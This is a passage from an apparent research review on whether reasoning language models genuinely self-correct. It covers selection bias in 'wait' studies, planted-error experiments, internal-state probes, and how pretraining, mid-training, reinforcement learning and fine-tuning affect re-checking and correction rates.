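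Recoveries include lucky guesses, which can be roughly estimated from the published figures at two thirds of all recoveries for thinking models. These models scored 81.4% overall on MATH-500, and traces without a failure were 96% to 99% accurate, so about 30% of their traces must have contained a failure. About 12% of all traces therefore contained a failure but still reached the correct answer, and the judge labelled 7.9% of all traces as lucky guesses. Lucky guesses make up a similar share of recoveries for instruct models.

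Lucky guesses also affect the 39-point difference. In the text models, the judge found self-correction in 46.2% of lucky guesses and 24.0% of traces with sound reasoning. In some apparently successful corrections, the model may have changed its mind, reasoned badly and still reached the right answer.

### Why the two studies disagree

Models mostly correct themselves when an attempt is already going wrong, and this alone can make self-correction look harmful even when it helps. Suppose a model attempts a problem 100 times. In 60 attempts it makes no early mistake, and 57 of these end correctly. In the other 40 it makes an early mistake. It tries to correct 20 of these and succeeds in 10, and the 20 it leaves alone all end wrong. Accuracy is then 50% in attempts with a correction (10 of 20) and 71% in attempts without one (57 of 80), a lift of −21 points. Yet the corrections raised the number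 of correct answers from 57 to 67.

Comparing 100 attempts at the same problem does not remove this bias. The bias could account for the negative gap that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found, even if shifts were helping. It cannot explain the other study's positive difference, because it should have lowered that figure too.

The studies also counted different events as self-correction. Nyandwi and colleagues' broad definition would include repairing the double count in the counting problem, whereas d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro required a change of plan and told their human annotators to ignore small arithmetic fixes. A model that abandons its whole approach is probably having more difficulty with the problem than one that repairs a slip. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's data are consistent with this. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at a temperature of 0.7, mathematics traces with any cue phrase were 4.0 points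 less accurate than the rest, while traces that the judge identified as containing a real shift were 13.9 points less accurate.

Shifts are also hard to identify. The human check of the judge covered only 20 traces, and the average kappa between pairs of annotators was just 0.42.

The two studies also gave their judges different information. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro gave their judge the problem and the trace but not the correct answer, so their labels avoid the bias that knowing the answer may have introduced in the other study. That bias would inflate the lift of self-correction, but neither study measured its size.

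The limit on response length could also affect whether self-correction leads to a correct answer. Under a limit of 750 tokens, a model that drops its approach after 600 has only 150 left and may run out before it reaches an answer. Nyandwi and colleagues allowed their text models between 8,192 and 32,768 tokens.

Training probably accounts for part of the difference. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 had only a short GRPO run, so they resemble the instruct version of Qwen3-4B more than the thinking version. On the same problem, the instruct version's accuracy was 8 points higher in responses with self-correction than in those without it, compared with 27 points higher for the thinking version. This is the cleanest comparison between kinds of model in either study, because the two versions are the same size and were assessed by the same judge. However, their training differed in several ways, so the comparison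 doesn't identify which part of it was responsible.

Model size is a weaker explanation, since larger models do not necessarily show a stronger association between self-correction and correct answers. The negative gap on the same problem was as large for Qwen2.5-7B as for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In a family of Qwen3 models that read images, the lift associated with self-correction fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion.

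### Forcing a second look

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by making a model reconsider every answer, whether or not it has made a mistake. The instruction to reconsider that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used, which raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy in mathematics by 8.4 points, had different effects on the larger models:

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
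|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

Triggered reconsideration made Llama less accurate, although the paper describes its benefit as reliable. Llama fixed wrong answers about as often as Qwen2.5-1.5B, which corrected about 23% of them, but it lost accuracy because it abandoned many more of its right answers than Qwen did.

Reconsidering an answer helped Qwen2.5-1.5B most when the model had been uncertain the first time. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They tried three differently worded instructions to reconsider. With each, when the first attempt's entropy was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a correct second answer were 2.2 to 2.5 times as high, after controlling for whether the first answer was right.

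Because the model reconsiders only when someone tells it to, these results still do not show what its own corrections achieve.

### Following a planted error to the answer

Injecting errors also avoids the selection problem. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in solutions that a model had got right, then had the model continue to a final answer. They might change a number or assert that a wrong option was correct. The model could then ignore the error and still answer correctly (silent bypass), point it out and recover (self-correction), or follow it to a wrong answer (error propagation).

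Of 21,238 continuations by Google's Gemma-2-9B, 45.3% were silent bypasses, 26.9% were self-corrections and 27.8% propagated the error. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the model reached the right answer 96% of the time but pointed out the error in only 1.6% of cases, so visible correction was almost never necessary there. The table shows how often each model followed the error to a wrong answer.

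| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B | Llama 3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama propagated inserted errors more often on tasks they found harder, and difficulty mattered much more than the kind of alteration. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in Gemma's solutions to multi-step arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, 64.5% of continuations propagated the error, compared with 3.9% for the same kind of change on GSM8K. The models were therefore least likely to recover on the problems where they would make the most mistakes themselves.

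The DeepSeek model followed errors less often and pointed them out more often, in 46.0% of cases on MMLU and 42.3% on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu attribute this to reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek made its distilled models by supervised fine-tuning on R1's output, without reinforcement learning, so the model would have learned any such habit by imitation. The test was also easier for this model because the researchers planted its errors in the solution it writes after its reasoning trace. If the trace was still in view, the model could have found the right answer there.

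The split between bypass and self-correction depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Across four versions of them, bypasses made up anywhere from 4.0% to 89.2% of the continuations that didn't propagate the error. Two people labelled 500 continuations and found that the main version counted too many self-corrections. They agreed with the study's labels in 96.2% of cases when deciding only whether the error had propagated, so propagation is the safer measure. But the study's labels still overstated propagation on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, the error had propagated in 44% of continuations according to those labels and 24% according to the two people, though even 24% was higher than on the other two benchmarks.

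These rates don't measure how often a model that points out its error goes on to reach the right answer, because the study counts a continuation as self-correction only if the model recovers. If the model notices the error but fails to fix it, the study counts the continuation as error propagation.

Other researchers have removed steps instead of altering them. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the steps in models' traces had little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. It also describes a 2024 New York University experiment in which strings of dots could substitute for written reasoning. Re-checking might therefore help partly by giving a model more tokens to compute with, whatever those tokens contain. Neither result is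 specific to self-correction, and deleting only the re-checks from a trace would be a more direct test.

### Turning points and internal uncertainty

A model may also write "wait" out of habit when it has already settled on an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal states, to predict the model's final answer to multiple-choice questions. They applied the probes throughout the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and had another language model mark turning points such as backtracking.

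The researchers found turning points almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction changed substantially, and concluded that these passages reflect real uncertainty. *Reasoning Theater*, the summary published by their company, Goodfire, reports a weaker link. Responses in which the probe was highly confident contained half as many turning points as less confident ones. This is a clear difference, but the confident responses still contained many. Individual turning points also did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's confidence. A "wait" is therefore some evidence that the model is uncertain about the problem, but weak evidence that it is changing its mind at that moment.

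This supports the selection explanation, because uncertain responses would probably be less accurate even if every revision helped. The data from d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro fit it less well. Qwen2.5-1.5B's higher-entropy traces contained fewer shifts in mathematics, although they contained more in crosswords and Rush Hour. The measures are different, since a model can be unsure how to word its next sentence but sure of its answer.

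Once the probe could confidently predict DeepSeek-R1's answer, any further re-checking added little accuracy on two benchmarks. When Goodfire's researchers stopped the model as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 96.7% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, they saved 33% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. These results are consistent with the finding, covered under supervised fine-tuning, that checks after a first answer mostly confirm it.

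## Pretraining and mid-training data

Reinforcement learning can make re-checking more common only if the model already does it sometimes. A base model imitates many kinds of text, including forum threads in which people retract claims and textbook solutions that contain no mistakes, so it may be able to backtrack but do so in very few samples.

If a base model backtracks in 1 of every 1,000 solutions and GRPO samples 16 solutions per problem, the chance that a group contains any backtracking is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%. The other 98.4% of groups contain no backtracking to reinforce. If the model backtracked in 1 of every 10 solutions, about 81% of groups would contain some.

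Even when backtracking does appear, GRPO reinforces it only if the solution ends correctly, and most strongly if the group's other solutions are wrong.

Rarity also slows learning because each update that reinforces a rare continuation raises its probability by an amount roughly proportional to its current probability. For the same advantage, a behaviour that is 100 times rarer appears 100 times less often, and each appearance adds about a hundredth as much, so its probability grows about 10,000 times more slowly at first. A run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's may overcome this, but a short run may end before the behaviour becomes noticeable.

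### Planted errors during pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) looked for self-correction in models that were still in pretraining. The researchers mostly used other language models to introduce small errors into correct solutions, leading to wrong answers. They then added "Wait," to the end of each altered solution and let the model under test continue. Their six datasets covered school arithmetic (in two versions), mixed reasoning, trivia, and predicting the inputs and the outputs of short programs. They tested 40 checkpoints from the 7, 13 and 32 billion parameter versions of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3.

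In 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset, the model recovered from at least one planted error, but this is a weak test because each dataset had between 605 and 9,070 problems. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76. Some of this probably reflects general ability, because a stronger model can ignore the flawed solution and solve the problem afresh, and the study counts any correct answer as reflection. On the two arithmetic datasets, however, recoveries in which the model acknowledged a mistake rose steeply with compute (a correlation of 0.86), while recoveries without any mention of an error showed no trend.

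The researchers also varied the ending on one arithmetic dataset. Without "Wait,", later checkpoints still recovered more often than earlier ones. Accuracy was much higher with "Wait, I made a mistake", and plain "Wait," fell in between. When the model acknowledged an error after plain "Wait,", it did as well as with "Wait, I made a mistake". Otherwise, it did about as well as with no added text. The added word clearly caused some of the recoveries. It is less certain that acknowledging the error helped, because the model may do so mainly on problems where errors are easy to spot.

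Models had more trouble with their own errors. Essential AI collected wrong answers from the checkpoints themselves and again added "Wait,". Only 154 of the 240 combinations produced a correction. Averaged over the six datasets, pretraining compute correlated more strongly with acknowledging an error (about 0.72) than with reaching the right answer (0.36). The test was also unusually hard, since it kept only problems that every checkpoint of a given size had got wrong.

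Both tests contain only flawed solutions, so they can't measure false alarms. The experimenters also supplied the word that prompted the model to recheck the solution. Kou and colleagues found that, unprompted, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model writes "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and the further-trained versions they tested never write it. After pretraining, the model could sometimes recover when prompted, but it rarely prompted itself.

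### Reflective text in DeepSeek-V3-Base

Liu, Chen and colleagues gave base models 500 problems from the MATH training set and sampled eight responses to each at a range of temperatures. They found that nearly all the models sometimes showed self-reflection, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

To detect reflection, they combined a keyword search with labels from GPT-4o-mini, because each made errors that the other could catch. They left "wait" and "try again" out of the search because these phrases produced too many false positives. Even "check again" could produce a false positive, for example in a response that was only trying one value of k after another. GPT-4o-mini wrongly labelled as reflective a response that only stepped down from 496 to 492 in search of a multiple of both 3 and 4.

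The researchers counted a problem as showing self-reflection if any of the eight responses to it did, which makes the behaviour look more common than it is. If 5% of responses contained self-reflection, about 34% of problems would be counted as showing it.

Their printed examples also differ in whether they show self-correction. In one, DeepSeek-V3-Base writes "Aha!" when it finds a useful identity, but it isn't correcting anything. In another, while counting the entries in Pascal's triangle, it writes, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and then gives a correct formula. The second example shows the model changing course before any reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that ordinary web text is enough to produce this behavior, because DeepSeek's pretraining data included many reasoning traces.

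### Qwen and Llama under the same reinforcement learning

Base models that differ in how often they check their work may also differ in how much they gain from reinforcement learning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen-2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game where the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. For example, the player can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

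They trained both models for 250 steps with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates advantages with a second learned model instead of comparing solutions within a group. Both models started with similarly low accuracy. From about step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

GPT-4o-mini counted four behaviours in the responses:

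- Verification means checking a result, for example against the target.
- Backtracking means abandoning an approach after finding that it fails.
- Subgoal setting means dividing the problem into smaller steps.
- Backward chaining means working back from the target.

Before training, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama did, and more often than the far larger Llama-3.1-70B, which rarely backtracked. Verification and backtracking became more common as Qwen improved, while Llama showed little of any of the four throughout training. Later in training, Qwen stopped writing out its checks and tried one combination after another.

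This comparison is only a correlation, because the two model families also differ in their pretraining data and design.

### Priming Llama with example traces

To test for a cause, Gandhi and colleagues changed Llama's behaviour before reinforcement learning began. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve Countdown games using specified behaviours, then fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of the resulting traces. They called this small amount of supervised fine-tuning "priming". As controls, they primed other copies with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text as long as the real traces. They also made a set of traces that all had the right behaviours but wrong answers. In a separate experiment, they continued pretraining Llama on selected text.

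| Model before reinforcement learning | Countdown result after it |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, unchanged | About 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unchanged | About 30% |
| Llama primed with all four behaviours | Similar to Qwen or better |
| Llama primed with the behaviours but wrong answers | Same as with correct answers |
| Llama primed with empty or placeholder reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Llama after further pretraining on text rich in the behaviours | Similar to Qwen |
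| Llama after further pretraining on text with few of them | Limited improvement |

The Llama comparisons are experiments because the researchers started with the same model and varied its training before applying the same reinforcement learning. The placeholder control rules out length as the explanation. The wrong-answer set shows that Llama didn't need examples of correct solutions to benefit.

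It is less clear what the models learned from the traces. Even a trace with a wrong answer shows how to search through combinations of numbers, which placeholder text does not. All five sets of traces built around particular behaviours also included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether verification would have been enough without it.

During reinforcement learning, backtracking and verification became more common in the model primed with all four behaviours, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. However, each of the declining behaviours persisted in a model primed with only that behaviour and backtracking. Priming Qwen with empty reasoning was harmful, because the model then stopped exploring the behaviours it had shown before.

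### Further pretraining on filtered text

Priming on Countdown traces teaches the behaviours in the same game later used to test them. To try more general text, the researchers used Qwen-2.5-32B to search 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. Backtracking and verification were infrequent even there. The researchers then built one dataset from OpenWebMath documents that contained the behaviours and another from documents with little sign of them, and used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite both as questions, thoughts and answers. Each dataset had 8.3 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the number in one of Olmo 3's mid-training runs. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen when it had first been trained on the dataset with the behaviours, but not when it had been trained on the other.

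The two datasets matched in format and size, so the comparison is good evidence that the content of pretraining text affects what reinforcement learning later achieves. It is weaker evidence about unmodified web text, because the rewriting instructions explicitly required the behaviours to appear in the thoughts for the first dataset but not for the second. The datasets therefore differed both in the choice of documents and in the demonstrations that a Qwen model added. All the experiments also used Countdown, with models of 3 billion parameters.

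### Where "wait" enters

Kou and colleagues tracked only the word "wait", which let them study many open models over the course of training. They treated the word as nearly absent if a model wrote it fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate was 0.04 at the end of the first pretraining stage and 4.03 after mid-training, when the developers added reasoning traces.

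The table shows this change alongside three models from other routes. Each cell gives the value before and after the training named.

| Model | Training | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | Under 0.01 → 3.25 |
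| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Zero-RL | 71.2% → 79.0% | Under 0.01 → 0.29 |

The two 32-billion-parameter models both started from Qwen2.5-32B, though their starting scores differ because the researchers used a different prompt template for each. They reached similar accuracy, but the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces wrote "wait" regularly, while Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote it four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

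The wider sample fits this pattern. The researchers examined 18 zero-RL runs from nine Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral base models that lacked the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs, and similar phrases such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not replace it. Developers had fine-tuned another 14 models on reasoning traces, also from bases without the word, and 13 of these wrote it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The exception was OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which, as mentioned earlier, tends to write "but" instead.

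General-Reasoner is the exception among the zero-RL runs. Its base, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and reinforcement learning raised the rate more than a hundredfold. Many of the new uses begin a correction, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." The same recipe applied to Qwen3-14B-Base left the rate at 0.04. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in the smaller base because a late stage of Qwen3's pretraining contained more reasoning-related and synthetic data. It is unknown whether that data included reasoning traces.

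These histories show when the models began to write "wait", but not which training examples caused it. Mid-training changes many things at once, and the Olmo 3 checkpoint before it solved almost no MATH-500 problems. A model that barely attempts the problems has few occasions to write "wait", so a different prompt might have elicited the word more often. In a small experiment, the researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which lacks the word, on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait,", and its rate rose to 7.52 per 1,000 tokens. A modest number of examples can therefore teach a model to use the word, although later reinforcement learning may multiply or eliminate its use, depending on the training recipe.

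Models can check their work without writing "wait". Qwen2.5 base models almost never write the word, but a Qwen2.5 model showed the most verification and backtracking in the Countdown study. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models tend to write phrases such as "double-check" and "re-evaluate", while Llama models more often write "think again". The origin of "wait" is therefore good evidence about how a style of reasoning spreads between models, but much weaker evidence about where error correction comes from.

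### Mid-training mixtures that help reinforcement learning

Developers now deliberately include reasoning data in mid-training. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that logic and reasoning made up about 40% of a 60-billion-token mid-training run for the Laguna models, and that tuning the ratio of examples with reasoning to examples without it was critical. Most experiments on such mixtures measure accuracy and response length, so they provide only indirect evidence about self-correction.

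In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama-3.2-3B respond to reinforcement learning as well as Qwen2.5-3B does. Under GRPO, with 16 solutions per problem, the unmodified Llama learned to state an answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit. They then mid-trained copies of it on 20 billion tokens of different data and applied reinforcement learning again. MegaMath-Web-Pro, a refined collection of mathematical web pages, led to large gains, while FineMath-4plus, another collection, led to small gains and more of the same repetition.

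Replacing a tenth of the web text with short worked solutions did not improve results after reinforcement learning. Long reasoning traces, which can contain reflection and backtracking, improved them considerably. However, the runs with long traces also had a limit of 8,192 tokens per response instead of 4,096, so the higher limit may explain part of the improvement. The long traces also made training unstable, with responses suddenly growing longer and accuracy collapsing. Wang and colleagues stabilized training by raising the length limit in stages. After 220 billion tokens of mid-training in total, the version trained on long traces matched Qwen2.5-3B.

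A base model's scores before reinforcement learning predicted these gains poorly. Checkpoints with 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mid-training scored about the same beforehand, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better afterward. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a more extreme case, also with Llama-3.2-3B. After reinforcement learning, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 6.8% for the original model and 14.8% for a version further trained on FineMath. Additional training on questions joined to their answers raised this to 20.7%, although that version had scored only 0.1% before reinforcement learning. Their gain from FineMath was larger than Wang and colleagues' gain from FineMath-4plus, perhaps because the two groups used different reinforcement learning recipes.

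*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal et al., 2026) extended the comparison to seven base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, using mid-training runs of about 27 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning applied directly to most of the base models tested left AIME scores near zero. Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning raised the average over six reasoning benchmarks from under 12 to between 29 and 42. The choice of data also mattered more in mid-training than in reinforcement learning. Including science data in mid-training added 17 to 28 points to GPQA-Diamond scores during reinforcement learning, while changing the mixture of reinforcement learning problems made a difference of less than 2 points.

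The comparison with base models that had no mid-training was not quite fair. Runwal and colleagues chose the mathematics problems for reinforcement learning by testing a mid-trained model and keeping those it solved exactly once in 16 attempts. Most base models would probably solve such problems far less often, leaving them little to learn from. Mid-training also used extra computation. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) held computation fixed in a smaller controlled pipeline and still found that mid-training plus reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar tasks.

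A model can generate useful mid-training data itself, without a stronger model. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solve about 7,000 school arithmetic problems in up to 64 ways each. Their prompts drew on strategies from George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards. They kept correct solutions that followed the intended strategy and trained the model on them. This barely changed its accuracy on a single attempt. After GRPO, though, the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts was 2.3 to 6.6 percentage points higher, depending on the benchmark, than for a model given GRPO without this mid-training.

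RRV and colleagues explain the benefit by calculating how much one update changes the probability of a sampled token:

- If the model gives the token a probability of 1 − ε, the change is about ηAε².
- If the token is one of N equally likely options, the change is about ηA(1/N)(1 − 1/N).

Here η is the learning rate and A is the advantage. When the model gives the sampled token a probability of 99%, the change is 0.0001ηA. When four tokens are equally likely, it is about 0.19ηA, nearly 1,900 times as large. If the advantage is negative, the probability taken from the sampled token goes mainly to the other likely tokens.

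The same reasoning could apply to re-checking, although the experiment varied problem-solving strategies and did not test re-checking. Suppose a model makes an error, carries on and gets the answer wrong. The penalty for the wrong answer shifts probability towards "wait" if that was already a likely continuation after the error, but does almost nothing to encourage a re-check if the model gave "wait" almost no probability.

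## Supervised fine-tuning on examples of correction

Supervised fine-tuning can directly make a model likely to re-check its work by training it on examples that contain re-checks. Nearly all the fine-tuned models that Kou and colleagues examined began to write "wait" after such training. Learning to write the word after a mistake and then fix the mistake is harder, and experiments have given conflicting results on how much of that skill imitation can teach.

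### What imitation rewards

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to reduce its loss on each example:

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here p is the probability the model assigns to token x_t given the earlier tokens in the example, and the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose an example trace for the counting problem reaches 70, continues with "Wait", subtracts 10 and ends with 60. The loss rewards the model for predicting the wrong total of 70 just as it does for predicting "Wait" and 60. Developers can mask the mistaken step, which means leaving its tokens out of the sum, so that the mistake stays in the model's input but the model isn't trained to produce it.

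Learning when to check its work reduces a model's fine-tuning loss only slightly. Suppose "wait" follows one step in ten in the training traces. A model that cannot distinguish these steps from the others minimises its loss by giving "wait" a probability of 10% after every step. Its average loss from predicting whether "wait" comes next is −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9, or about 0.33 per step, while a model that predicted this perfectly would have a loss of zero. If a step has 50 tokens, the difference is less than 0.01 per token.

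Perfectly predicting where "wait" appears in a trace would not be the same as detecting errors, because the writer may often put "wait" after correct steps. The examples also show how to fix the writer's mistakes, but after training the model continues its own text and makes its own mistakes, which the examples may not cover.

Some newer methods change the objective to deal with these problems. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses preference training, which makes a correction more probable relative to the wrong step that would otherwise come next. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) trains a model on its own attempts and applies the loss only from the first error onward.

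### How often a re-check changes the answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured what reasoning models do after they first reach an answer. The researchers collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. A language model marked each line that gave a candidate answer, and the researchers defined a reflection as the text between one candidate and the next. People checked 426 of these marks and judged 94% to be correct.

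More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. Reflections that corrected a wrong answer usually made up less than 2% of all reflections. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure makes re-checking look less useful than it is, because most first answers were already right. In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues used a detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, and average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. If the whole drop came from lost corrections, the full traces corrected about a fifth of the answers that were wrong at first (3.8 of 19.1 percentage points), but some of the drop may have come from the detector stopping the model too early. Like other counts of changed answers, the 2% figure also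 leaves out corrections made before the first answer.

### More reflections and more corrections in the training data

The researchers then varied the number of reflections in the training data. They took long traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that stated the correct answer more than six times. They cut each trace at each of its first six candidate answers and had the original model write a final answer from there. This gave six datasets, one for each cutoff, of 28 million tokens each. Because traces with more reflections are longer, the dataset cut at the sixth candidate covered 3,405 problems, while the one cut at the first covered 6,754.

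Kang and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on datasets with different numbers of reflections. With traces from Qwen3-8B, the models trained on the most reflections scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the fewest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points and later reflections for only 0.3, although the models wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per response. Kang and colleagues suggest that the reflections in the training data showed the models several ways to solve each problem, which helped them solve new problems at the first attempt.

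This experiment gave the models little chance to learn correction. All the training traces ended with the right answer, even those cut at the first candidate answer, so the added reflections must mostly have confirmed answers that were already right.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the proportion of traces that contained corrections. For each of about 6,000 problems, they found one trace by Qwen3-8B in which at least one wrong candidate answer was changed to a right one, and another in which every candidate was right. They built five datasets with different proportions of the two kinds. The table gives the correction rate, which is the chance that a wrong candidate answer is followed by a right one, and the final accuracy.

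| Training traces with a correction | Llama correction rate | Llama accuracy | Qwen correction rate | Qwen accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 4.6% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 4.3% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

Neither model corrected more of its wrong answers when trained on a larger share of corrective traces. This is good evidence that adding such traces to an already reflective dataset does little to improve self-correction. It is weaker evidence about training on corrections in general, because the traces in the 0% dataset could still contain repairs made before the first answer. A trace also needed only one wrong-to-right change to count as corrective, and that change could be a few sentences among thousands of tokens.

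*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the flat correction rate as evidence that fine-tuned models, unlike models trained with reinforcement learning, write reflective text without acting on it. But Kang and colleagues found much the same pattern when they compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 points in one model and 4.6 in the other, while the contribution of later reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

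### Training on planted errors

A more direct approach is to plant errors in the training data and show the model how to fix them. The idea comes partly from self-driving research. A system that learns only from good driving can drift out of its lane, because no example shows it how to return. Developers can artificially shift the camera's position during training and teach the system to steer back.

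In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried the equivalent with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The models multiplied four-digit numbers and solved 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. The researchers trained one version of each model only on correct solutions and the other on a mixture in which 20% of solutions contained one to four planted errors. After each error, such as 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252, the solution continued with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The researchers masked the error itself.

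The planted errors raised accuracy by less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku, they raised it by roughly 10 points for Qwen and Llama but not at all for Gemma.

The researchers then gave the error-trained models partial solutions that ended in a mistake. Some mistakes came from the program that had planted the training errors, and others came from the version of the model trained on correct solutions. In Sudoku, Qwen flagged 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the model-made ones. In multiplication, Gemma flagged 83% of the planted errors but only 20% of the model-made ones. Qwen flagged 78% of the model-made errors in multiplication but corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the planted ones. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the original error.

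Wu and colleagues found that the planted errors in multiplication resembled real ones, so a difference between the two does not explain the result there. They took 100 real mistakes from each model and had their program generate 10,000 possible errors for each step. The program produced the exact mistake at least once in 95% to 99% of cases.

They conclude that the location of each error a model makes is what matters. A program plants errors at random, often in steps that the model could do correctly. The model can detect such an error by redoing the step and getting a different result. When the model makes the mistake itself, redoing the step is likely to produce the same wrong result, so the model doesn't detect the error. This would also explain why Qwen sometimes announced a mistake and then repeated it.

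The conclusion is limited because the model-made errors came from a sibling of the error-trained model, not from that model. The researchers also counted a correction only if it came immediately after the set phrase, and they did not measure how often the models flagged correct steps. They suggest that their results help explain the success of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, but they did not run reinforcement learning on these tasks for comparison.

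A small pilot suggests that the mismatch between planted and real errors is not the only obstacle. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on corrections of the models' own errors. The models became better at predicting verified corrections, but none recovered more often when it had to continue from an error. Larger amounts of correction data sometimes lowered accuracy elsewhere.

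*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. The researchers altered models' internal states to push their answers off topic, and counted how often the models stopped and started again. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1-8B on synthetic examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to improve the answer. The researchers tested only one training recipe.

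### The self-correction blind spot

Models may also fail to correct errors that they are able to fix. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own response. For example, the user might ask for 1 + 1 and suggest 3, or the model's response might already contain "The answer is 3." Tsui defined the self-correction blind spot as:

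Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's response) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

On school arithmetic, Llama 3.1-8B reached the right answer in 65.2% of cases when the error was in the user's message, but in only 1.9% when the error was in its own response. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or about 97%. The average blind spot for 14 models not trained for long reasoning was 64.5%.

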